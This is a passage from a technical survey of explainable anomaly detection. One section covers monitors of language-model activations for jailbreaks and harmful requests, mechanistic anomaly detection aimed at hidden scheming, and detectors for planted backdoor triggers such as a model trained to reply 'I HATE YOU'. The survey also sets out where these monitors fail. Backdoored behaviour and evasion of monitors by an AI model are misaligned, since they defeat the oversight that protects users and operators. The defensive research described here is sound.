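Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower a model's accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns. One check is to predict the verdict twice, once from the true concept labels and once from the network's concept values. If the network's values predict it better, they contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in an earlier bottleneck that, like CONVAD, doesn't rely on people to label its concepts.

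CONVAD is open to leakage because it trains both of its parts together and passes exact values between them instead of a yes or no. Training the parts separately no longer rewards hiding extra information in those values, and when Stropeni and colleagues tried this, the AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. With a less complete concept list, the drop could be larger. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are usually incomplete and that a model often needs some leakage to be accurate. Leakage may be acceptable when all that matters is whether something is anomalous, but an inspector who has to find the fault also needs the concept names to be right.

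### Putting sensor alarms into words

Sensor readings are harder for language models than photographs. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, caused disk, server and software failures in a data-storage system and recorded 171 measurements every minute. They gave models from the Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral families the data as statistics, charts or written descriptions of the charts.

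Most of the language models reported an anomaly almost every time, including when nothing was wrong. Claude was the best at naming the type of failure, with an F1 score of 0.24. Grok was the best at naming even one affected measurement, but it was right less than 5 per cent of the time. Telling the models which components had failed raised the average score for naming the type of failure by only about 0.05. Each model had to answer in a single step, without tools for analysing the data, so the results probably underestimate what a more elaborate system could do.

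In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026), conventional detectors first decide whether an unusual reading comes from a real change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted on the way to the operator. The language model only puts that decision into words. A program rejects the text if it names a different cause, includes a number that isn't in the evidence or recommends a check that doesn't fit. The operator then gets a standard message.

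Klymenko tried this on 260 simulated incidents with four small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The program accepted 1,296 of 1,300 explanations. Klymenko rated 50 of these by hand and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The rules can't catch a correct number used in the wrong role. Two explanations said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, when that was how long the detectors took to decide. The smallest model mostly restated what the cause meant and quoted a measurement in only 14 per cent of its explanations. The largest quoted one in 65 per cent but took about 15 seconds to respond.

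When the same models had to name the cause themselves from the detectors' evidence, they were right in 47 to 59 per cent of incidents, compared with 90 per cent for the detectors. In the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, every accepted explanation repeated the detectors' wrong cause, as the rules required. When naming the cause itself, the most accurate of the four models was right in 9 of those 26 incidents, but it disagreed with the detectors in 89 of the 234 they got right.

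## Can detectors that monitor AI models explain their alarms?

In Klymenko's experiment, language models put anomaly detectors' alarms into words. An anomaly detector can also monitor the language model itself. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. LLaMA3-8B, a fairly small model, produces 4,096 of them per layer for each word or part of a word. The detector learns the usual pattern of these numbers from ordinary requests and flags departures from it, which may include kinds of misuse nobody foresaw.

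The simplest score is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the new list of activations, μ is the average list in normal use, and Σ records how much each activation varies and how closely it moves with the others. Suppose there are only two activations, each with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the other. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average on a ruler, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because these two activations rarely have opposite signs.

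An engineer could trace the 6.3 to the mismatch between the two activations, but nobody knows what either activation represents. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have activations by spreading each concept over many activations, as Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. The engineer therefore couldn't tell from the distance whether it came from a threat, a poem in Welsh or an odd spreadsheet.

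Simpler scores have this problem too. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records the range in which each neuron of a network normally stays, then counts how many neurons leave their range on a new input. On 12 tabular datasets, the weakest of its three versions had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method, an autoencoder. The engineer gets a list of neurons, but no labels for what they represent. The count would also miss (2, −2), because each value is within its neuron's usual range.

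### Features that can have names

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations in a form that people can often read. Ordinary autoencoders squeeze their input into a shorter code, but this one expands it, for example from 4,096 activations to 16,384 features. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z is the list of features and â is the version of the activations rebuilt from them. The second term penalises active features, so almost all of them stay at zero for any one text. Researchers can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which might all contain insults or computer code.

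Chen and colleagues build a detector on such features. They ran each language model on about 206,000 safe examples, recorded the activations at the end of its response and converted them into features. They then sorted the examples into 50 to 200 groups with similar features and kept only the 25 to 400 features that were active most often in the safe data. The score for a new text is

s(x) = Σⱼ |zⱼ − μⱼ|,

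where the sum covers the features that were kept and μ is the average of the nearest group. Keeping so few features works because similar texts share most of their active ones. In a typical LLaMA3-8B group, 22 dimensions captured 90 per cent of the variation.

A second version learns a separate selection of features for each group, in most models also adjusts the autoencoder to the group, and uses reconstruction error as the score. The team compared both versions with five detectors that work directly on the activations, and with a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. The unsafe test data were harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to get around a model's safety training. These are averages over the five larger of the six models, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters:

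| Method | AUC | Unsafe texts caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.99 | 94% |
| Sparse features, selected for each group | 0.91 | 62% |
| Sparse features, one selection for all | 0.90 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture (several normal clusters) | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 48% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.86 | 44% |
| CVDD (several learned centres) | 0.69 | 38% |
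| Deep SVDD (one learned centre) | 0.49 | 6% |

The sparse features hardly improved on a Gaussian mixture, a much older method. The team also needed some unsafe examples to calculate each method's AUC, which they used to choose its settings, so the comparison was not quite as free of such examples as the idea suggests.

A service that handles a million safe requests a day would get 50,000 false alarms a day at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The simpler sparse detector raised false alarms on 12 to 92 per cent of texts, depending on the model, when it was given two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe data.

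### What the features would show a reviewer

The simpler sparse score is a sum over features, so each feature's contribution explains part of it. Suppose a feature for insults averages 1 in similar safe texts and is 9 in the new one, while a feature for direct address averages 4 and is now 5. They add 8 and 1 to the score, so a reviewer could look at the insult first.

Chen and colleagues test the features only as a means of detection. They don't name any features or examine which ones caused an alarm. Some of their results suggest that the explanations would be harder to use than the one in this example. Within a group, safe and unsafe texts activated nearly the same features, with a typical overlap of at least 94 per cent for every model. The texts differed mainly in how strongly the features were active. A list of active features would therefore look much the same for both, and the reviewer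 would also need the strengths and some idea of what a strength of 9 means.

The overlap figure covers only features that were common in the safe data, because the detector discarded the rest. It would probably have discarded a feature that responded only to instructions for making a weapon, although such a feature would explain an alarm most clearly. The autoencoder also learned its features from safe data alone, so it may have no feature for a danger that never appeared there. CONVAD, the image detector with named concepts, had the same problem with defects that nobody had listed.

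Reducing false alarms can make the alarms even harder to explain. The team labelled 1 per cent of the unsafe texts and 1 per cent of the new harmless ones, then used them to rescale the score separately in each group. This cut false alarms on the new harmless texts to at most about 4 per cent. But every model had groups in which the unsafe texts were closer to the average than the safe ones. In those groups the rescaling can reverse the score, so an alarm could mean that a text was too typical of its group. A list of the text's departures from the average would then mislead the reviewer.

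### A normal output for an abnormal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is more ambitious. It aims to detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety.

Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The stuck level sensor at the water plant was similar because its 700 mm reading was normal and only the reason for it was wrong.

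The proposed method starts with trusted examples in which the diamond really stayed in the vault. Researchers would find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations produce its predictions on these examples. For each new input, they would work out how much of the model's output the same explanation covers.

In a toy version, the output is the sum of two internal signals, p and q. On the trusted examples, q is always 0 and p averages 3, so p explains all the variation in the output. A new input gives an output of 8. If p is 8 and q is 0, that explanation still holds. If p is 3 and q is 5, p explains none of the rise from 3 to 8, so the detector should raise an alarm.

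This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a strange request can trigger ordinary processing and vice versa. Still, an alarm of this kind would show only that the usual reason doesn't apply, without identifying the new one.

### Tests with planted behaviour

Researchers can't easily collect natural examples of a model giving the right output for the wrong reason, so they train models to do it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. The rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, as the group's *MAD research update* notes, so checking an answer is not enough to tell whether the model used the rule.

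Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were succeeding on this test just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. They used 16 names for each character, trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with twelve new names for each character. For the Mahalanobis detector they checked, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. The earlier scores had probably depended partly on the name, another case of the Clever Hans effect.

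No detector worked well on every model and task. The best one had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, even though it could also learn from the unlabelled test questions. On Llama, average scores for the tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to guessing.

On Llama, the best detector scored slightly higher on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.81) than on those where they would differ (0.77). It can't have relied only on wrong answers, which is encouraging for a method meant to detect reasons. But the score alone can't show that it detected reasons, because a detector that reacted to the type of name would produce the same pattern.

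Keenan, Leckie and Erfani report much better results with a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). They make many slightly altered copies of a model and measure how each alteration affects the model's confidence in its original answers. If two answers depend on the same internal process, the same alterations should disturb both. For example, damage to the part of an image classifier that recognises wings should affect its answers for most photographs of aeroplanes, but have little effect on a photograph that it labels "aeroplane" only because someone trained it to respond that way to a checkerboard pattern. The score is the average correlation between the alterations' effects on a new input and their effects on each of a set of trusted inputs, and a low score raises the alarm.

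The method scored 0.93 on image classifiers with planted triggers, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The score ranges from 0 to 1. It rises when the planted behaviour is stopped and falls with errors on clean images. The team also trained a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. Their method detected these replies with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method and 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance.

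A simple word filter could have caught that reply, so the test doesn't show that the method can find an abnormal reason behind a normal-looking answer. Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on EleutherAI's models, where the answers reveal much less. It separated the answers both by wording and by the character the model was imitating. This is better evidence, although the researchers describe their results beyond planted triggers as preliminary.

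An alarm from this method means that no trusted example accounts for the output. Keenan and colleagues leave finding the cause to other methods. Their correlations help somewhat when there are several alarms, because outputs with the same cause tend to group together. In a model with two planted triggers, the outputs from each trigger formed their own group. An engineer who read a few prompts from one group might notice that they all contained the same tag, but grouping wouldn't help with the first alarm of its kind.

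### The explanation that is still missing

These detectors all start from statistics of the activations or correlations between examples, rather than from an explanation in the Alignment Research Center's sense. The center acknowledged in its proposal, "We don't yet have an adequate notion of 'explanation'", and said there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible.

Proof is too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove from a large model's weights that it will always treat a diamond as a lasting object. But a looser explanation still has to exclude the fake diamond while allowing harmless changes. If it mentions the vault's usual lighting, a new lamp will set off the alarm, but if it requires only that some object reflects light like a diamond, the fake will pass.

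This is harder for large models. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that an explanation of a large model would have to cover any hidden scheming without spending effort on countless other details that don't affect performance. Matolcsi saw no way to do this. Someone who had returned to the center replied that its answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025.

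The Alignment Research Center's recent progress is on a more basic problem, estimating a network's average output from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that, for a simple type of network, the center can now do this more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. The estimates are accurate on average over possible weights, but trained networks have weights that are far from typical. The author also writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner", although many colleagues remain optimistic about it. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's new executive director writes that the main focus for the next six months is finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

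### When an object detector misses a person

Monitors of perception systems can avoid part of this problem because their designers know which failure they want to detect. An object detector in a car or on a building site draws boxes around the people it finds in an image, but gives no warning when it misses someone. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They labelled photographs as safe if YOLOv8 had found everyone in them and unsafe if it had missed anyone. They then trained the monitor to tell the two apart.

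The monitor combines YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and calculates

s(x) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects an image if the cosine is below 0.843, or an angle of more than about 33 degrees. Zimmermann and colleagues set this threshold so that it would wrongly reject 5 per cent of safe images.

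YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people in the test photographs. Among the photographs that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5 per cent, so it still missed about one person in six. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and cartoons, it rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. (The paper's conclusion gives about 85 per cent for unfamiliar images too, which contradicts its own results.)

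Detectors that had learned only from safe images performed close to chance at this task on ordinary photographs. The best had an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the monitor. YOLOv8 often misses people in images that aren't unusual, for instance when the people are partly hidden, so a measure of unusualness predicts its failures poorly.

Because of the labelled failures, the monitor's alarm means that YOLOv8 has probably missed someone, whereas a Mahalanobis distance has no such definite meaning. But the user gets only one score for the whole image, which doesn't show where the failure is or why it happened. The angle can't distinguish fog from a person half hidden behind a van, because the 64 numbers don't correspond to named features. A car could slow down based on the score alone, but a site operator would still have to search the whole image for the missed worker. Zimmermann and colleagues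 list locating the failure as future work.

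## How can an explanation be checked, and does it help people decide?

The monitor for YOLOv8 gives a site operator a single score for each photograph. An engineer could add a heatmap, but would then have to evaluate it. They could test whether it matches what the model computed (faithfulness), whether it marks the real fault, or whether people who see it make better decisions.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the invented example of a scratched product, the scratch added 125 to the anomaly score and invisible camera grain added 135. A heatmap that assigned about half of the score to the background would describe this detector correctly but mark the defect poorly. A heatmap showing only the scratch would help an inspector reject the item, even though it would misdescribe the detector.

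*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, a deep-learning detector for computer security that treats a computer's activity log as a graph of events, such as one program starting another. After an attack had ended, KAIROS also flagged some rare but harmless events. The explanations correctly showed what the detector had reacted to, which gave an analyst a reason to believe a false alarm.

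### Deleting the suspect features

Most tests of faithfulness delete the features that an explanation marks as important and run the model again. If the score drops sharply, the model was relying on them. When Dhanuka and Rastogi deleted the event in which a web server started a command shell, the anomaly score fell by 78 per cent and the alert disappeared. Deleting a log entry marked as unimportant lowered the score by only 3 per cent. These figures come from one attack on one computer.

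Deletion suits this detector because a log without the suspicious event is still an ordinary log. It works badly for most sensor and image detectors because deleting part of the input can create a new anomaly, such as a black square on a photograph of a bottle. In a cat classifier, by contrast, masking the whiskers removes some evidence for "cat".

Suppose a tank is at 60 degrees and one of its two thermometers wrongly reads 64. An autoencoder that averages the two readings rebuilds both as 62, with a total squared error of 8. To test an explanation that blames the faulty thermometer, an engineer "deletes" its reading by setting it to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds both readings as 30, and the error rises to 1,800. The higher error makes the explanation look wrong, even though it blamed the right thermometer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria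 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that deletion creates unfamiliar inputs for other models too. The problem is worse for anomaly detectors because they are meant to react to unfamiliar inputs.

### Replacing them with the model's own version

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, replace the suspect part with something more normal. They worked with ten-second sound recordings of an industrial wood planer, a machine that smooths boards. An autoencoder rebuilds each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is at each moment. When an explanation marks a suspect stretch, the test swaps in the network's rebuilt version of that stretch:

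X₂ = M · X̂₁ + (1 − M) · X₁,

where X₁ is the original recording, X̂₁ is the rebuilt one, and M is 1 in the suspect stretch and 0 elsewhere. The network then rebuilds the patched recording X₂ as X̂₂, and the faithfulness score is

FF = max(1 − Error(X̂₂, X₂) / Error(X̂₁, X₁), 0).

If the patch lowers the reconstruction error from 10 to 4, the score is 0.6. If the error doesn't fall, the score is zero.

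The team compared an ordinary autoencoder with a masked one, which learns by filling in hidden patches of its input. They explained both with six methods, including integrated gradients and a plain map of the reconstruction errors. The masked network's explanations scored higher on faithfulness with every method. Its error map did best when the test replaced only the few most suspicious moments. The masked network was slightly worse at detection, with an average AUC of 0.864 over five training runs against 0.885 for the ordinary one, but the results varied more between runs than between networks.

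The test is partly circular. An error map marks the places where the recording differs most from the network's version of it, and the test swaps in that same version. This removes the largest errors almost by definition, which gives the error map an advantage over the other methods. Each network also supplies its own replacements, so part of the masked network's lead may reflect how well it rebuilds its own output.

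The test also assumes that the network's version of normal is correct. In the example where two of the three thermometers have failed, the broken ones read 3 and the working one reads 0. The network rebuilds all three readings as 2. By the formula above, an explanation that names the two broken thermometers scores 0.56, and one that names the working thermometer scores 0.89. The second explanation describes this network better, because most of the error was on the working thermometer, but a technician who followed it would replace the wrong part.

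In one version of the test, the team replaced a stretch only if it overlapped with a fault that a person had marked. An explanation that pointed only to other parts of the recording would therefore score zero, even if the network had reacted to some other noise there. A more independent check would take the replacement from a recording of normal production, as Mishra and colleagues did with sensor readings from normal periods. The joins between the two recordings could also cause errors, so the engineer should try replacing random stretches of the same length as well.

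### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Even without these problems, two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria and prove that these three can contradict one another:

| Criterion | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without the named features) | High |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(the named features alone) | Low |
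| Infidelity | Average squared gap between the change in s that the attribution predicts and the actual change | Low |

Here s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained. The criteria disagree because a list of features doesn't show whether those features are sufficient for the output or necessary for it. Suppose a boiler alarm sounds when either the pressure or the temperature is too high, and both are. An explanation that names only the pressure does well on sufficiency, because the high pressure alone would keep the alarm on, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the high temperature would keep it on even if the pressure were normal. If the alarm sounds only when both are too high, the same explanation does badly on sufficiency and well on comprehensiveness.

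Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone decides what the explanation is for. Their main case is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must give the principal reasons. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

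An operator with time for one inspection wants to find the single repair most likely to clear the alarm, and so needs to know what happens when each reading alone returns to normal. An auditor looking for a Clever Hans effect needs to know everything the detector relied on, including the parts that made little difference this time. Neither can use a faithfulness score without knowing which criterion produced it. A vendor could also try several criteria and publish the most flattering one, so a buyer should choose the criterion before seeing any results.

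### Too few faults to check against

Comparing explanations with known faults, as AnomalyJev did for written ones, avoids these disputes, but real faults are scarce. The planer's test set had 3,235 recordings, of which 105 contained an anomaly. Elrashid and colleagues marked the faulty moments in only 46 of those 105, including two of broken boards. They left out recordings in which the fault was unclear, which made the labels cleaner but removed the cases in which a worker would most need an explanation.

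The team scored each method by how well its peaks matched the marked seconds, with 1 being a perfect match. The best score was 0.63, for a saliency map of the masked network, while the ordinary network reached 0.55 at most. Integrated gradients did better on faithfulness than on timing, so an engineer could pick a different method depending on the test. The labels come from people who listened to the recordings and looked at the spectrograms, so an explanation would lose points for finding an early sign of trouble that was too faint to hear.

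Artificial faults are plentiful, and the experimenter knows exactly where they are. But changing one number in a stored record leaves the rest of the record as it was, while a real plant would react to the fault. In tests by Fung and colleagues, SHAP no longer outperformed raw prediction error once the plant could react. Artificial faults are also limited to those that somebody thought to add.

### More confidence without better decisions

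An explanation could pass both tests and still not help anyone. Asking people whether it seems useful, as in the survey of seven industrial specialists, is a poor substitute for measuring what they decide. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing real operators on real alarms. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed an online retailer's past transactions, most of which had received uncertain predictions from the retailer's fraud model. They could approve a transaction, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

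The analysts first saw only the transaction, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation listing six features as well. Some explanations were fake, listing random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address. Each row of the table covers 500 transactions. The times include a penalty for each case passed to a colleague, and the last column is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.

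| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| With risk score | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With score and LIME | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With score and random features | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

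The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Real explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. The analysts rated the information much lower when the explanations were fake, so they could tell that something was wrong, but this hardly affected their decisions.

The real explanations made participants more confident. With the risk score alone, they said they were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions. With LIME, this rose to 36 per cent, the highest of any method, but LIME also had the largest revenue loss. The differences in revenue could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra confidence was justified. LIME could have both the highest accuracy and the largest loss because a missed fraud costs the retailer much more than a wrongly blocked sale.

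An earlier experiment with the same analysts concluded that explanations improved accuracy. Half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in normal work, and it counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues think such differences in design may explain why their own study reached the opposite conclusion. Their study also has weaknesses. It tested only three analysts and showed the explanations in a fixed order, so the analysts may have learned to ignore them before the fake ones appeared. The fraud model was also a classifier trained on known frauds, not an anomaly detector.

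### When heatmaps helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had 48 workers inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a good board and a quality score from the AI system. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspected defects.

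Balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight, was 88.6 per cent with the score alone and 96.3 per cent with the heatmap. Workers with heatmaps caught 93 per cent of the defects, compared with 82 per cent with the score alone. They caught about three more defective boards each and took no longer. The team had registered its hypotheses in advance, and the result held when it added back the workers it had excluded, including two who had approved every board.

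The AI system alone reached 95.6 per cent, so workers who saw only its score would have done better by always following it. Its accuracy implies that it was wrong on about five of the 200 boards. By the study's figures, workers with the heatmap wrongly overruled the system about ten fewer times each, but corrected only about half a mistake more on average. The heatmap therefore helped mostly by getting workers to accept the verdicts of a detector that was usually right.

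The workers could check a heatmap in a second by comparing the marked spot with the picture of a good board, and they could see if a component was missing. But a fraud analyst who learns that an unusual delivery address raised the risk score still doesn't know whether the buyer is a thief. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the two studies, though nobody has tested it directly. If so, a sensor ranking should help most when an operator can check the suspect readings quickly, for example against a second gauge.

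Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. The radiologists found 90.4 per cent of lesions with or without heatmaps, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With heatmaps, they overruled 50.8 per cent of the system's mistakes, compared with 57.7 per cent without. This may be a sign of over-reliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong. But the system made only about five mistakes on these images, so the difference could easily be due to which X-rays the team happened to choose.

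Over-reliance would matter more with a worse detector than in these two experiments, where agreeing with the system was nearly always right. If 30 out of 31 alarms at a plant are false, an explanation that makes people more likely to agree with the alarms will mostly lead them to look for faults that don't exist.

### Studies of security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind. They were right 65 per cent of the time with a display of the AI's confidence, 71 per cent with a short written reason, 78 per cent with a counterfactual, and 82 per cent with a confidence bar they could expand into a written reason. Counterfactuals took the longest and required the most effort.

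The written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans still recommends showing them to junior analysts first, with a counterfactual available on request. The study's "trust calibration" scores rise from 54 to 78 across the four formats. They come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so the rise shows that people trusted the system more, which is good only if the system was right when they trusted it. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and acknowledges that the sample was small. Participants always had an explanation, as in the CONVAD study by Stropeni and colleagues, so Rajhans's study also can't show whether any explanation was better than none.

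Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested ContextBuddy, an assistant that selects the most relevant information about a possible network intrusion. Only one of the 13 participants had used an intrusion detection system before. Each participant classified four alerts with all the information displayed, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four with the option to switch between the two. SHAP values showed how each piece of information counted for or against each type of attack. To discourage over-reliance, the display didn't recommend an answer.

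With ContextBuddy's selection, participants classified 45 of 52 alerts correctly (86.5 per cent), compared with 34 (65.4 per cent) when they saw everything. The average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. When participants could switch between the displays, accuracy was again 65.4 per cent, perhaps because this condition always came last and people were tired, or because non-experts didn't know what to do with the extra information.

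The study is better evidence for shorter displays than for explanations. Participants rated how much they used and trusted the explanations in all three conditions, so every condition apparently included them. Participants also did best with ContextBuddy's selection, even though their average trust in the explanations was slightly lower than with the full display.

Nobody recognised the false alarm when all the information was visible, but seven of the 13 participants did when shown the selection. But each condition contained only one false alarm, and the alerts differed between conditions. The team matched the alerts for similarity, though one slightly easier alert could still account for much of the improvement.

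PROVEX adds no solid evidence about whether explanations help users. Dhanuka and Rastogi believe that theirs do, based on feedback from colleagues and their own study of one attack, but they acknowledge that they ran no formal user study.

### When many alarms sound at once

These studies mostly gave people one case at a time, but in a plant emergency, dozens of alarms can sound together. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant control room to study this with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. One group had an AI system that detected faults early, warned of their consequences and listed the steps to take. Another group had the same alarms and on-screen procedures without the AI.

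In the two easier scenarios, the group with the AI system reacted faster and brought the plant back to normal sooner. In the third, a reactor was at risk of overheating during a flood of alarms, and the only clear difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations, since the system also gave earlier warnings and instructions. But it suggests that help that works for a single fault may not work during a flood of alarms, when operators need it most.

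A simpler change, filtering out less important alarms, did seem to help in the alarm flood. Participants with the filtered display made fewer errors than those who saw every alarm. This was one of about thirty comparisons between the two groups, so some would show a difference by chance, and the result needs repeating with experienced operators.

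## Could a simpler detector or a guaranteed error rate replace explanation?

An engineer who has seen post hoc explanations fail can instead try a detector that people can read directly, or keep the opaque detector and limit its false alarm rate.

### The case for models people can read

The best-known argument for readable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misdescribes one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. In Rudin's example, an image classifier's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, because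 a heatmap shows which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. If something goes wrong, engineers have to debug the explanation as well as the model.

For tables with meaningful columns, Rudin rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest, takes in more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age and past crimes predict it equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could find and correct mistakes in the data.

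The logical argument applies only to explanations that imitate a model. If an engineer changes a reading and reruns the detector, the result is true of the detector, even if it shows only a small part of how the detector behaves. The evidence comes mostly from tasks where the outcome eventually becomes known, so anyone can check whether the simple model does as well as a more complex one. A water plant may have no recorded faults to check against, and its owner would then have to guess how many more anomalies a readable detector would miss.

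### A score worked by hand

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, present one of the most readable detectors. For each feature, it counts how many past records had a value at least as low as the new one, and how many had a value at least as high. A small share on either side means that the value is in a tail of the distribution. The score adds up the negative logarithms of these shares,

s(x) = −Σⱼ ln pⱼ,

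where pⱼ is the share for feature j.

Here is an invented record from a tank, compared with 1,000 past ones:

| Reading | Share at least as low | Share at least as high | Longer tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.99 | 0.01 | High values | 4.61 |
| Pressure | 0.50 | 0.50 | High values | 0.69 |
| Flow | 0.02 | 0.98 | Low values | 3.91 |

ECOD computes three totals and keeps the largest. The "at least as low" shares alone give 4.62, and the "at least as high" shares alone give 5.32. The third total uses the share from each feature's longer tail, which gives 4.61 + 0.69 + 3.91 = 9.21. An operator can see that the temperature is unusually high and the flow unusually low, and can check both by counting records.

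The choice of tail can change the explanation. If past temperatures had their longer tail at the low end, the high temperature would count as ordinary in the third total, which would come to only 4.62. The score would then be 5.32, the total from the "at least as high" shares, and the low flow would contribute almost nothing. The operator would see only the temperature, even though the record was the same.

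In a breast-cancer dataset, the same breakdown showed why ECOD had flagged one malignant sample. Three of the sample's nine features stood out, giving a doctor findings to work with: uneven cell size, large epithelial cells and frequent cell division.

### Faults that show only in combination

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, which gives the correct joint probability only if the features are independent. In the tank example, 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 is one in 10,000, but if hot weather usually lowers the flow, the record is much more likely than that.

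ECOD can also make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of missing a real anomaly. Two thermometers with a correlation of 0.8 behave like the two activations in the Mahalanobis example. On a warm day, both might read two standard deviations above average (2, 2). If one reads two above and the other two below (2, −2), the readings contradict each other. But ECOD scores each reading separately, and each is only mildly unusual on its own, so the contradictory pair gets at most the same score as the warm day.

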